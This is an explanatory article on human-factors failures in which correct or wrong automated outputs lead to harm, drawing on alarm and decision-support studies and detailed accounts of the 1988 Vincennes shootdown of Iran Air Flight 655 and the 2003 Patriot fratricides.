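# When a correct AI output still leads to harm: failures in how results are presented and used

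## How a correct output can lead to harm

An artificial intelligence (AI) system, like any automated system, can give a correct result that still leads to harm. The person who needs the result may never see it, or may misread it, distrust it or have no way to act on it. Engineers and psychologists who study how people work with machines have long seen this problem in cockpits, control rooms and hospital wards. It now also arises when people consult chatbots about their health. Developers usually report how often a system is right, but that figure doesn't measure what people do with the result.

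### Outputs and outcomes

An output is the classification, score, warning, answer or summary that a system produces. It is correct if it matches the facts, or the agreed expert standard, when the system gives it. The interface is everything between the output and the user's decision, including the display, wording, timing, menus, alarms and the ways a user can respond. The outcome is what then happens to the people the decision affects. Many of these systems are decision support software, which advises a person who makes the final decision.

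Output and outcome can each be good or bad, which gives four situations. Take a pharmacy program that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct output** | The program warns of a dangerous combination and the doctor changes the prescription. | The program warns, the doctor dismisses the warning and the patient falls ill. |
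| **Wrong output** | The program gives no warning, but a pharmacist spots the combination. | The program gives no warning and the patient falls ill. |

This section covers the top right cell. A case can belong there even when the interface has no fault. The doctor may have read and understood the warning, judged the second drug worth the risk, and been unlucky. Knowing the outcome can also easily bias how people judge the decisions that came before it. Baron and Hershey (1988) gave people descriptions of medical decisions and money gambles, including all the information the decision maker had. People rated the same thinking as better when the result was favourable, although those who were asked said that results should not count. The definition of a correct output therefore refers to the facts at the time and leaves out the outcome.

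### The chain from situation to action

A correct output can do good only if seven steps go right: a person or sensor enters the situation into the system, the system produces the output, the interface shows it, and the user notices it, understands it, believes it and acts on it. In health communication, UNC School of Medicine's *Information Processing Paradigm* divides the effect of a persuasive message into attention, comprehension and acceptance, which correspond to noticing, understanding and believing.

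The right repair depends on which link broke. If a nurse never saw the warning, it needs to be more visible. If she saw it but took "elevated risk" to mean near certainty, the wording is at fault. If she understood it but did not believe it, her past experience of the system may be the reason, and making the warning more visible will not help. If she believed it but had no bed, no test and no colleague to call, the problem is not in the display. An early break also hides later ones, because unclear wording cannot mislead anyone until someone notices the warning.

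At the first link, a clerk might enter the wrong age for a patient. The software may then calculate correctly and still give an output that does not match the facts. That output is wrong by the definition above, even though the program worked as its designers intended.

### Holding the output fixed

Calling a failure interface-induced requires a reason to think that presenting the same output differently would have changed the outcome. One can test this by holding the output fixed, changing the presentation and checking whether the outcome changes.

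*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of alerting clinicians to a patient's suicide risk in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. A statistical model calculated each arriving patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. When the risk reached 2%, the records software randomly assigned the visit to one of two displays. One was a pop-up window that interrupted the clinician. The other showed the words "elevated suicide risk score" in a side panel, and hovering over them opened an identical pop-up. Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 121 of 289 visits with the interrupting window (42%) and in 12 of 307 visits with the side panel (4%). The model, the threshold and the available information were the same in both groups, so the display accounts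 for the difference.

However, the trial measured whether clinicians acted. The records showed no suicide attempt in either group during the following 30 days, and the trial was too small to detect a change in attempts, so it is unknown whether the quiet display hurt anyone. Even how often clinicians acted is somewhat uncertain, because the notes documented an assessment in only 63 of the 121 visits in which clinicians with the pop-up chose to assess the patient.

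A second experiment tests only whether doctors understand correct figures. In *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation* (2015), Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues invented a disease, "Green syndrome", so that doctors could not rely on experience. They told 874 doctors that a patient had a 50% chance of having it and had then tested positive. The test detected 60% of ill people and correctly cleared 90% of healthy ones, so the patient's new probability was 86%. Of the doctors who read those accuracy figures as text, 11.8% gave the right answer. The share was 39.9% with a graph that converts the old probability into the new one, and 35.3% with a tree diagram that counts patients out of 1,000.

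Doctors who saw the graph were also more likely to say they would treat the patient (65.1%, against 55.7% of those with text alone). When Ben-Shlomo and colleagues adjusted for each doctor's estimate of the probability, the graph's effect on treatment disappeared, which suggests that the graph had worked by changing what doctors understood. The patient was hypothetical, and it is unclear from the scenario whether treating at 86% is better than ordering another test, so the shift in treatment is not in itself a benefit or a harm. Even with the best of the four displays, about three in five doctors got the probability wrong.

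The test also applies to wrong outputs, where changing the presentation can limit the harm. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to choose between medical help and the police for men in a mental health crisis. Some participants received advice from a language model that the researchers had deliberately biased against Black and Muslim men. When the advice was phrased as a recommendation to call the police, clinicians' odds of doing so were about one and a half times as high for Black men as for white men. When the same model only flagged a risk of violence, the researchers found no significant difference.

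Changing only one feature of a display takes some care. In the hiring experiment in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), some participants saw an AI's reasoning appear word by word before they decided. Waiting might itself affect a decision, so the experimenters used a loading animation that lasted as long as the brief reasoning took to appear.

### Why accidents are weaker evidence

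Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in training, workload, temperament, case difficulty and everything else except the display. An accident happens once, to one crew or one ward, so the display's effect is hard to separate from the effects of those other factors. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner even though its Aegis combat system worked correctly, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), which emphasises the extreme stress on the crew. A poor display is another possible cause, but nobody can rerun the event with a better one to test this.

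Hindsight also biases judgments of fault. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) paired each of 21 anaesthesia cases with a version that differed only in whether the injury was mild or severe. Experienced anaesthesiologists were about 30% more likely to judge the care substandard when the injury was severe. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) gave 212 people accounts of three hospital incidents and varied how they ended. Ratings of staff responsibility rose from 2.99 on a five-point scale when the patient suffered little or no harm to 3.25 when the patient died. The shift was modest, but participants also chose 67 punitive recommendations after a death, compared with 42 after little or no harm. Patient safety experts showed the same tendency, but more weakly. If accident investigators behave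 likewise, they will tend to put too much blame on the operator and too little on the display.

Accidents are still indispensable evidence because they show what happens under real stakes and pressure. They also include deaths, which trials the size of Vanderbilt's can almost never record. Investigators can reconstruct an accident to identify the step that probably failed, and researchers can then test whether a different display would have prevented the failure.

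### Calibration and reliance

Four terms help describe whether users trust a system appropriately. Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 15% risk of illness, about 15% of them turn out to be ill. Overreliance means following a system when it is wrong, and underreliance means ignoring it when it is right. Underreliance is the more direct route from a correct output to harm. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. Kahn and colleagues divide its effects into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because no alert came, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction.

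Calibration matters because a single probability is hard to call right or wrong. The Vanderbilt model's scores averaged 3.3% for the 294 patients in the quiet-display group. If those scores were accurate, about ten suicide attempts would be expected within 30 days. The records contained none, so either the scores were too high for neurology patients or attempts went unrecorded. The two displays can still be compared because both groups had similar scores, but a clinician who ignored the side panel may have been ignoring an overstated risk.

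### When most warnings are false

Users can also learn to ignore a system that is accurate by the usual measures. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients are ill. A model has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of the ill, and 90% specificity, meaning that it clears 90% of the healthy. It flags 18 of the 20 ill patients. It also flags 10% of the 980 healthy ones, which is 98 people. The positive predictive value is the share of warnings that are true:

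18 ÷ (18 + 98) = 18 ÷ 116 ≈ 15.5%

More than five in six warnings are false because the illness is rare. If half of the 1,000 patients were ill, the same model would flag 450 ill and 50 healthy people, and 90% of its warnings would be true. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors often have a low positive predictive value. *Why better operators receive worse warnings* shows that skilled operators prevent many of the events that should trigger a warning, so a larger share of the warnings they get are false.

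A system that checks for danger many times a minute has many chances to be wrong. *Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy* describes a monitor for critically ill patients that distinguished well between danger and safety but sounded more than 41 alarms an hour, a high proportion of which were not followed by an event. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) reports that an experimental system that warns drivers of hidden hazards produced 58 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving, even with false positives limited to 1%. That rate is a rough estimate, extrapolated from about six minutes of recording.

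Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how people respond to alarms by putting 56 students in charge of a simulated chemical plant. The alarm's sensitivity and false alarm rate were the same for everyone, and only the frequency of real faults differed between groups. Where 10% of alarms were true, the students ended up responding to about 16% of them. Where 70% or 90% were true, they responded to almost all. In the three groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 of 35 students ignored more than 90% of alarms, while others responded to some and ignored the rest. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, had found that about 90% of 138 students responded to only some alarms, at a rate that matched the share of true ones.

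A user who answers 15.5% of the 116 warnings, and cannot tell which are true, will reach about 3 of the 18 ill patients whom the model correctly flagged. The other 15 will get no benefit from their correct warnings.

Ignoring alarms made sense for many of Manzey's students, because a right and a wrong response carried the same number of points. In medicine, the consequences are seldom equal. Answering all 116 warnings means making 98 needless checks to find 18 ill patients, or about 5.4 for each, which is worthwhile if the illness is grave and the check is a quick blood test. It can therefore be reasonable to ignore one alarm and answer another, even if both are right 15.5% of the time. When Manzey and colleagues let participants check an alarm against other data, participants ignored far fewer true alarms, although the workload from other tasks influenced how they responded.

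Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss warnings, including true ones, after seeing many that did not matter. False warnings are only part of the cause, as the effort of judging each message seems to contribute too. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), participants made a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice that was always appropriate. Those who rated themselves as experts still accepted it less and less as the session went on. They never learned whether the advice had been right, so its quality could not restore their acceptance. The decline was smaller when the AI withheld advice on some of the decisions. A driving experiment, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, also suggests that false warnings are not the only cause, because participants ignored the warning sounds whether or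 not they were highly reliable.

For rare conditions, the accuracy improvement that helps most is higher specificity. In the worked example, raising it from 90% to 99% cuts the false warnings from 98 to about 10 and lifts the positive predictive value to roughly 65%. But users who find that warnings are nearly always right have less reason to check them. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias, which leaves clinicians less able to catch the remaining errors.

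## The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The plane, an Airbus A300, was climbing out of Bandar Abbas, Iran, on its way to Dubai. The cruiser's crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards their ship, although the ship's radar had recorded the climb correctly. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his report and comments from the senior officers who reviewed it.

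Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and American warships had been escorting tankers through the Gulf since 1987. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the American frigate Stark by mistake. Commanders then received revised orders, which made clear that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. In late June 1988 Iran moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, where fighters and airliners shared an airfield, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the American holiday on 4 July. At 10:13 a.m. local time on 3 July, the Vincennes and another warship, the Elmer Montgomery, opened fire on Iranian gunboats. Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule, on a route that passed over the fighting.

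### Seven minutes and eight seconds

The Vincennes recorded its radar data and many of its operators' button presses on magnetic tape. Fogarty's team combined the tapes with testimony and radio recordings to reconstruct the 7 minutes and 8 seconds between detection and impact. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Local time | Distance from ship | Recorded altitude | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles | 900 feet | The radar detects the airliner, which receives the track number 4474. |
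| 10:18 | 44 miles | 2,500 feet | The track number changes to 4131. |
| 10:19 | 40 miles | 4,000 feet | The ship sends its first radio warning. |
| 10:20 | 34 miles | 6,160 feet | An operator reports an F-14. |
| 10:21 | 29 miles | 7,000 feet | The ship tells its task force commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. |
| 10:22 | 20 miles | 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire. |
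| 10:23 | 16 miles | 11,230 feet | Reports of a descent reach the captain late in this minute. |
| 10:24 | 12 miles, then 8 | 12,370 feet, then 13,500 | The captain turns the firing key at 10:24:05. The first missile hits at 10:24:43. |

The airliner's transponder, a radio that answers queries from ships and ground stations, independently reported a steady climb. It gave a height of 12,900 feet three seconds before impact. The aircraft was inside its assigned airway, which was 20 miles wide, and about 3.4 miles from the centre.

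Captain Will Rogers nevertheless heard that the aircraft was descending. According to the Department of Defense report, the distances and altitudes his crew gave him were correct until it was about 15 miles away, at roughly 10:23:45. The tactical information coordinator, an enlisted operator who passed air data to the commanders over an internal voice circuit, then began to report a falling altitude. Rogers turned the firing key about 20 seconds later.

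Several other operators remembered low altitudes. An air controller recalled 7,700 feet at 15 miles, where the tapes show 11,000. Another operator recalled 7,800 feet at 10 miles, where the tapes show about 12,950, and told the investigators, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind." These memories are weak evidence of what the consoles displayed before the launch. Fogarty traced one recollection of 7,800 feet to a moment 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the wreck was falling past that altitude.

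### What Aegis showed, and where

Aegis is the US Navy's system for tracking many aircraft at once and directing missiles at them. Rogers and his senior officers sat in the ship's combat information centre, facing four screens, each 42 inches square. The screens showed a map with a symbol for each ship and aircraft, a line for its speed and direction, and an optional text label. They could not show current altitude. To find it, an operator had to select the aircraft on his own console and read the figure from a small text display that also listed course, speed, distance and other data.

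A single altitude reading, such as 11,230 feet, does not show whether an aircraft is climbing. The reader has to remember an earlier reading, or wait for a later one, and compare the two. Flight 655 climbed at an average of about 30 feet a second, so a five-digit reading would have changed by only about 300 feet in ten seconds.

Rogers did not make this comparison himself. He had set his screen and console to follow the gunboats, and he usually left the text display to operators he considered better trained to read it. He therefore relied on voice reports for the aircraft's altitude. The ship's rules reserved the voice circuit for a few coordinators, but many other stations had connected to it on 3 July. The crew struggled to pass on information and had to keep switching between two circuits as the sound degraded.

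Another failure in identifying the aircraft involved its transponder. Warships query an aircraft's transponder, which replies in one or more modes, each with a code. Flight 655 replied only in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use, with the code 6760. The Vincennes's identification supervisor reported a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had seen it on a separate indicator, which picked up replies from only one area at a time, called the range gate. He had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The selection marker moved with the airliner, but the range gate stayed at the airfield because an operator had to move it by hand.

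Weather conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far, and Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. If so, the indicator correctly reported a real signal, and the supervisor attributed it to the wrong aircraft. The main Aegis system, which matched replies to individual aircraft, recorded only code 6760 for Flight 655.

After the supervisor's report, another operator attached the label "F-14" to the aircraft's symbol on the large screen. The command team could now see the wrong identification on a screen that could not show the correct altitude.

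The change in Flight 655's track number was another possible source of confusion. American and allied ships shared their radar tracks over a data link, and crews referred to each aircraft by a four-digit number. The Vincennes first gave Flight 655 the number 4474. The frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, then reported the same aircraft as 4131. Aegis matched the two reports, adopted 4131 and dropped 4474, which left the old number free for another aircraft. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis for which Dotterway interviewed Rogers, reports that the system did not alert operators when it made such a change.

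### Two accounts of the false descent

Fogarty's team could not reconcile the reports of a descent with the recorded data. It suggested that the coordinator might have read out only the distance, which was falling, and that listeners mistook it for altitude. He might also have confused the two figures on his display. Fogarty consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who proposed a deeper cause they called "scenario fulfillment". Once the coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, he may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, found this the most reasonable explanation, because the coordinator's console would have shown a steady climb.

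In *The Fog of War*, the Navy's historian, Cox (2018), attributes the false report to the track number. Cox writes that Rogers asked for an update on 4474, the number he had first heard, and was told it was descending at 450 knots. By then, 4474 belonged to an American navy jet over the Gulf of Oman, which was descending towards its aircraft carrier. If Cox is right, an operator correctly reported what his console showed, but for the wrong aircraft.

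Dotterway recounts the steps as Rogers described them to her. Another American ship had assigned track number 4474 to the jet, and the British destroyer Manchester brought that track into the data link the Vincennes was using. When Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, an operator typed the four digits on a keypad. If he had instead moved his cursor to Flight 655's symbol on the screen, he would have selected the airliner whatever its track number.

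The tapes support part of this account. At 10:21 the Manchester reported 4474 as a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. In the next minute someone at a Vincennes console selected 4474 for five seconds. The jet was then at 11,900 feet and flying at 448 knots. Two operators later remembered Flight 655 flying at 445 and 450 knots, although it never exceeded about 385. The ship's own report that day also gave 445 knots, so the crew may well have attributed the jet's speed to the airliner.

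The rest is harder to establish. Nobody recorded the internal voice circuit, so no tape can confirm Rogers's question or the answer. The Department of Defense timeline gives only one altitude for the jet, so it does not show whether the jet was descending. The jet disappeared from the ship's system about 40 seconds after the operator selected it, around or before the time the false reports began. The coordinator who made most of those reports remembered the track number changing while the jet was still more than 30 miles away.

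Fogarty wrote that no "track crossover" had occurred, but he meant that no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at once. This doesn't rule out that somebody typed in the old number, 4474. That mistake could explain an early report of a descent, at around 20 miles, more easily than the repeated reports inside 15 miles. Rogers himself told Dotterway that the track number was only part of the explanation.

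### Whether a better display would have stopped the launch

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the altitude error was probably not decisive. He argued that an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship. This one had taken off from a military airfield during a battle, was heading straight for the Vincennes and had not answered warnings. Crowe also doubted that the F-14 label made much difference, because without it the crew would still have treated the aircraft as an assumed enemy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, he told reporters that the report of a descent came after Rogers had received permission to fire.

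However, Rogers had not yet decided to use that permission. He held fire at 20 miles because his ship had detected no radar signals from a fighter, which suggests he was still weighing the evidence. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis.

The correct altitude alone would have left some doubt about whether Flight 655 was a threat. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) explains that naval officers generally do not regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and are more suspicious of one below 10,000. Flight 655 spent its last two minutes between those heights. A steady climb would have been better evidence that it was not attacking, so a display that made the climb obvious would have helped more than one that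 only added the altitude to the large screen.

How far the existing display was to blame also depends on what the commanders were looking at. Nobody can establish this, because the investigators could not recover data from the consoles of Rogers and his two senior officers in the room. Crist believed that Rogers's air-warfare adviser could have seen the climb with a quick look at his own console. The adviser testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable and "had no reason to doubt them." His mistake was therefore to rely too much on colleagues, whose word he accepted over the output of an accurate machine.

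At 10:21 an officer on the Vincennes correctly read the aircraft's altitude as 8,000 or 9,000 feet and saw that it was slowly rising. He jumped up and told Rogers and the adviser that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The information was available on the existing equipment, and at least the correct conclusion reached the captain, but it did not change the belief that the aircraft was an F-14.

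Stress probably contributed to this. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and the crew turned sharply at 30 knots to aim the other. The ship heeled over, books and equipment fell from the desks, and the lights on the large screens flickered. The tapes also show how an operator could misread even an explicit instruction. During the final minute or so, Aegis prompted the ship's anti-air warfare coordinator to select a weapon. He pressed "engage" or "assign" five times before pressing the button for the missile. He was new to the position, so inexperience may have mattered as much as stress. His errors suggest that the crew might not have taken in an extra arrow on a screen.

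Cox places more weight on how the ship came to be in a battle. Rogers had lobbied for a more active role than air defence, and other sailors called his ship a "robo-cruiser". That morning he took the Vincennes well away from its assigned station. A superior ordered him back, but when his helicopter reported gunfire, he went back out at full speed. He then entered Iranian territorial waters, against standing orders and without the task force commander's knowledge. Fogarty judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and the navy disciplined nobody. A clearer altitude display would not have kept the ship out of the battle, and the battle made an approaching aircraft look like part of an attack.

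The warnings to the airliner also had an interface problem. Cox counts seven on a military distress frequency and three on the international one. None went out on the air traffic control frequencies the pilot was using. American ships in the Gulf each had only one radio suitable for civil frequencies. It was already tuned to the distress channel, and changing its preset frequencies could take more than an hour. The messages addressed an "unidentified aircraft" or an "Iranian fighter" and gave its course and speed. The Department of Defense report found that such warnings did not make clear to pilots which aircraft the ship meant. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to listen to the distress channel. Rogers counted the pilot's silence as a sign of hostility.

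### The frigate Sides

The Sides offers a rough comparison because it tracked the same aircraft and also heard that it was an F-14. Its captain, Commander David Carlson, aimed his missile radar at the aircraft, a step that usually makes a military pilot react, but saw no response. The aircraft was climbing gradually, and Carlson detected no radar signals typical of an F-14. Cox writes that Carlson concluded it was a civilian airliner but did not transmit this because he assumed the Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had better information.

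The official investigation records Carlson's judgment more cautiously, stating that he considered the aircraft no threat, partly because of its path relative to his ship and partly because of the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Those reasons would apply even if he still thought it might be a fighter. One crew member on the Sides was more definite, identifying it as a regular commercial flight from its altitude and transponder code. Another remembered that the two of them had told the tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. The crew of the Sides may therefore have failed to pass on the correct identification among themselves as well.

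The comparison suggests that a crew could recognise the climb without a special display. It does not isolate the effect of the Vincennes's equipment, because the Sides was not fighting gunboats and the airliner was not flying directly at it.

### New displays and how they performed

Fogarty recommended that the navy reassess the large screens so that they could show altitude, and look for a way to make the identification range gate follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted a marker such as "ascending" or "descending", and wanted the most important data together on the large screens so that commanders would not have to look between displays. Neither man asked for an alert when a track number changed. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced in August 1988 that the navy would modify the displays.

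The navy also began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Hutchins and colleagues cite both the Vincennes and the Stark as its origin, because the two captains had made opposite mistakes. Rogers fired on a harmless aircraft, while the Stark's captain did not fire on one that then attacked his ship.

Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that experienced officers in simulated missions confused track numbers (recalling 7033 as 7003, for example), remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and attributed events to the wrong aircraft. Some kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of new information. Officers therefore made the errors described in both accounts of the Vincennes without being under fire. This weakens the idea that only the terror of a real battle could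 have produced the error in 1988, though it does not settle which error occurred.

The researchers designed displays that reduced how much officers had to remember. An arrow beside the altitude showed whether it was rising, falling or constant. A side view plotted each aircraft's height against its distance from the ship and replayed its path, so that an officer could recognise a normal climb at a glance. Another panel listed the assumptions behind the current assessment and the evidence for and against it, so that an officer who took an aircraft for a fighter would see the facts that did not fit.

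Eight teams of expert naval officers tested an earlier version of the system in a simulator. Each team went through four crowded, ambiguous scenarios, two with its usual displays and two with the prototype added. With the prototype, the teams needed significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical aircraft and ships early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. Observers who checked once a minute found the officers attending to the new displays about two-thirds of the time.

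The researchers could not measure each part's contribution separately, so the experiment does not show whether the altitude arrow helped. More defensive action against real threats would have helped the crew of the Stark, but the passengers of Flight 655 needed the Vincennes to hold fire, and none of those three measures counted attacks on harmless aircraft.

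## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003, where the machine was wrong

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Unlike in the Vincennes case, the system's output was wrong, and both times the crews believed it. Patriot's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. Ten days later, it reported a ballistic missile near Karbala, where an American F/A-18 was flying.

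A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station in a truck, where two soldiers watch the screens. The software classifies each object the radar tracks by its flight path and other features. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only after an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot's role in Iraq was to intercept ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles.

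### The Tornado, 23 March

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. At 2:48 a.m. local time, Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They queried the object's transponder and got no reply. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did. Their missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

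The Tornado had just begun its descent, so its flight profile met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The software misidentified the aircraft even though it worked as its programmers intended.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the Tornado's destruction, which includes the missile's flight. The shortest figure, less than ten seconds, comes from *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, mentions it in passing while explaining how fast crews must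 respond to ballistic missiles. The Ministry's figure is probably more reliable, because the board had statements from British and American witnesses. It would also mean the crew had some time to look for contrary evidence, which would have been nearly impossible in ten seconds.

The board found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. It also thought a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder had failed. This crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, because its own battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely alone.

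The lack of a transponder reply was weaker evidence than it seemed. The battery could query Mode 4, an encrypted identification signal, but lacked the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. Silence could mean an enemy, a broken transponder or a friendly aircraft that would have answered in Mode 1. The Tornado's identification equipment did have a fault, most likely a failed power supply. If the fault silenced every mode, loading the Mode 1 codes would not have saved the aircraft, although the board listed their absence as a contributory factor.

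The Tornado's crew also had a display problem. They had checked that the identification switches were in the right position, but the cockpit gave no warning of certain power failures. Procedures existed for flying without a working transponder, but the crew did not know about the fault and so could not follow them. The commander of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every type of failure.

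US Central Command's investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board found more causes, including the army's training, which taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system but did not focus on identifying false alarms.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted targets double-checked before Patriot could fire again. As Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017), batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. If anyone returned a launcher to ready while the system was reporting a missile, the launcher would fire without a further command.

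On 2 April, two F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's version of events. One Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery. Each report made the operators at all three places more confident.

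The tactical director at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the battery's system was in automatic mode. The launchers fired, and Lieutenant Nathan White died in his F/A-18. The standby arrangement was supposed to give people a chance to catch a wrong classification, but it depended on the director knowing a setting at another site. That setting's hidden effect on the order made the wrong classification more dangerous.

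*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes what the second battery's crew saw. Riggs, a television reporter, had travelled with the battery before the shootdown but relied mostly on unnamed sources for the event itself. These sources said the screen showed a highly credible ballistic missile, unlike any false track the crew had seen. The symbol indicated that several batteries were tracking it. The display gave a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at the crew's position. The crew could have opened a tab that showed the object's speed, but the launchers fired before anyone checked it. Riggs describes the interval only as seconds.

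Whether the tab would have exposed the error depends on what the radar was tracking. Central Command concluded that operators had mistaken the aircraft for a missile, in which case a speed reading should have raised doubts. Hawley believes the track was false, caused by electromagnetic interference between radars, and that the Patriot missile flew towards a target that did not exist, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18. A false track might well have had a missile's speed, in which case the reading would not have raised doubts.

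*An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, by Massachusetts Institute of Technology professor Theodore Postol, describes how two similar radars tracking one aircraft could create a "ghost" target. If he was right, the batteries' agreement was poor confirmation, because their radars could have caused the same error together. Either explanation is hard to test because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working.

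In two other cases, crews rejected similar classifications. Riggs's sources said a battery about 100 miles to the south saw the other F/A-18 turn into a ballistic missile on its screen. That crew had more time, and although its officers had orders to launch, they waited to examine the flight data and held fire. The next day, the battery involved in White's death saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. If these accounts are accurate, crews could override Patriot when they had time or a recent reason to doubt it.

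An Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director, saying there had been enough evidence to stop the missile after launch. Hawley called this "an obvious example of hindsight bias". Central Command said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Supervisors who could not check the system

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air defence branch, asked Hawley's laboratory to find out how the Army had reached this point. Vane described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The researchers read the inquiry documents, interviewed staff and watched Patriot crews train. Of the 11 targets American batteries had fired on during the invasion, nine were Iraqi missiles and two were friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%.

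Hawley traced the problem to Patriot's design. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, where aircraft and missiles were harder to tell apart. The Army at first advised crews to avoid the automatic mode, but they used it against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and its apparent success made the Army trust it more.

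As the Army automated more of Patriot, its operators became supervisors who watched the computer's results and were supposed to step in when it made a mistake. In automatic mode, they had few chances to influence a decision to fire. Tests before 2003 had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects. The developers assumed that operators would compensate but never tested whether they could, and the crews' training did not include the test findings.

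That training consisted largely of drills, so crews became good at routines but had little practice in questioning a classification. Hawley's main conclusion is that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. The operator can overrule the system, but this does little good if they can't recognise when they should. Hawley complains that developers and commanders nevertheless treated the presence of an operator as proof of human control.

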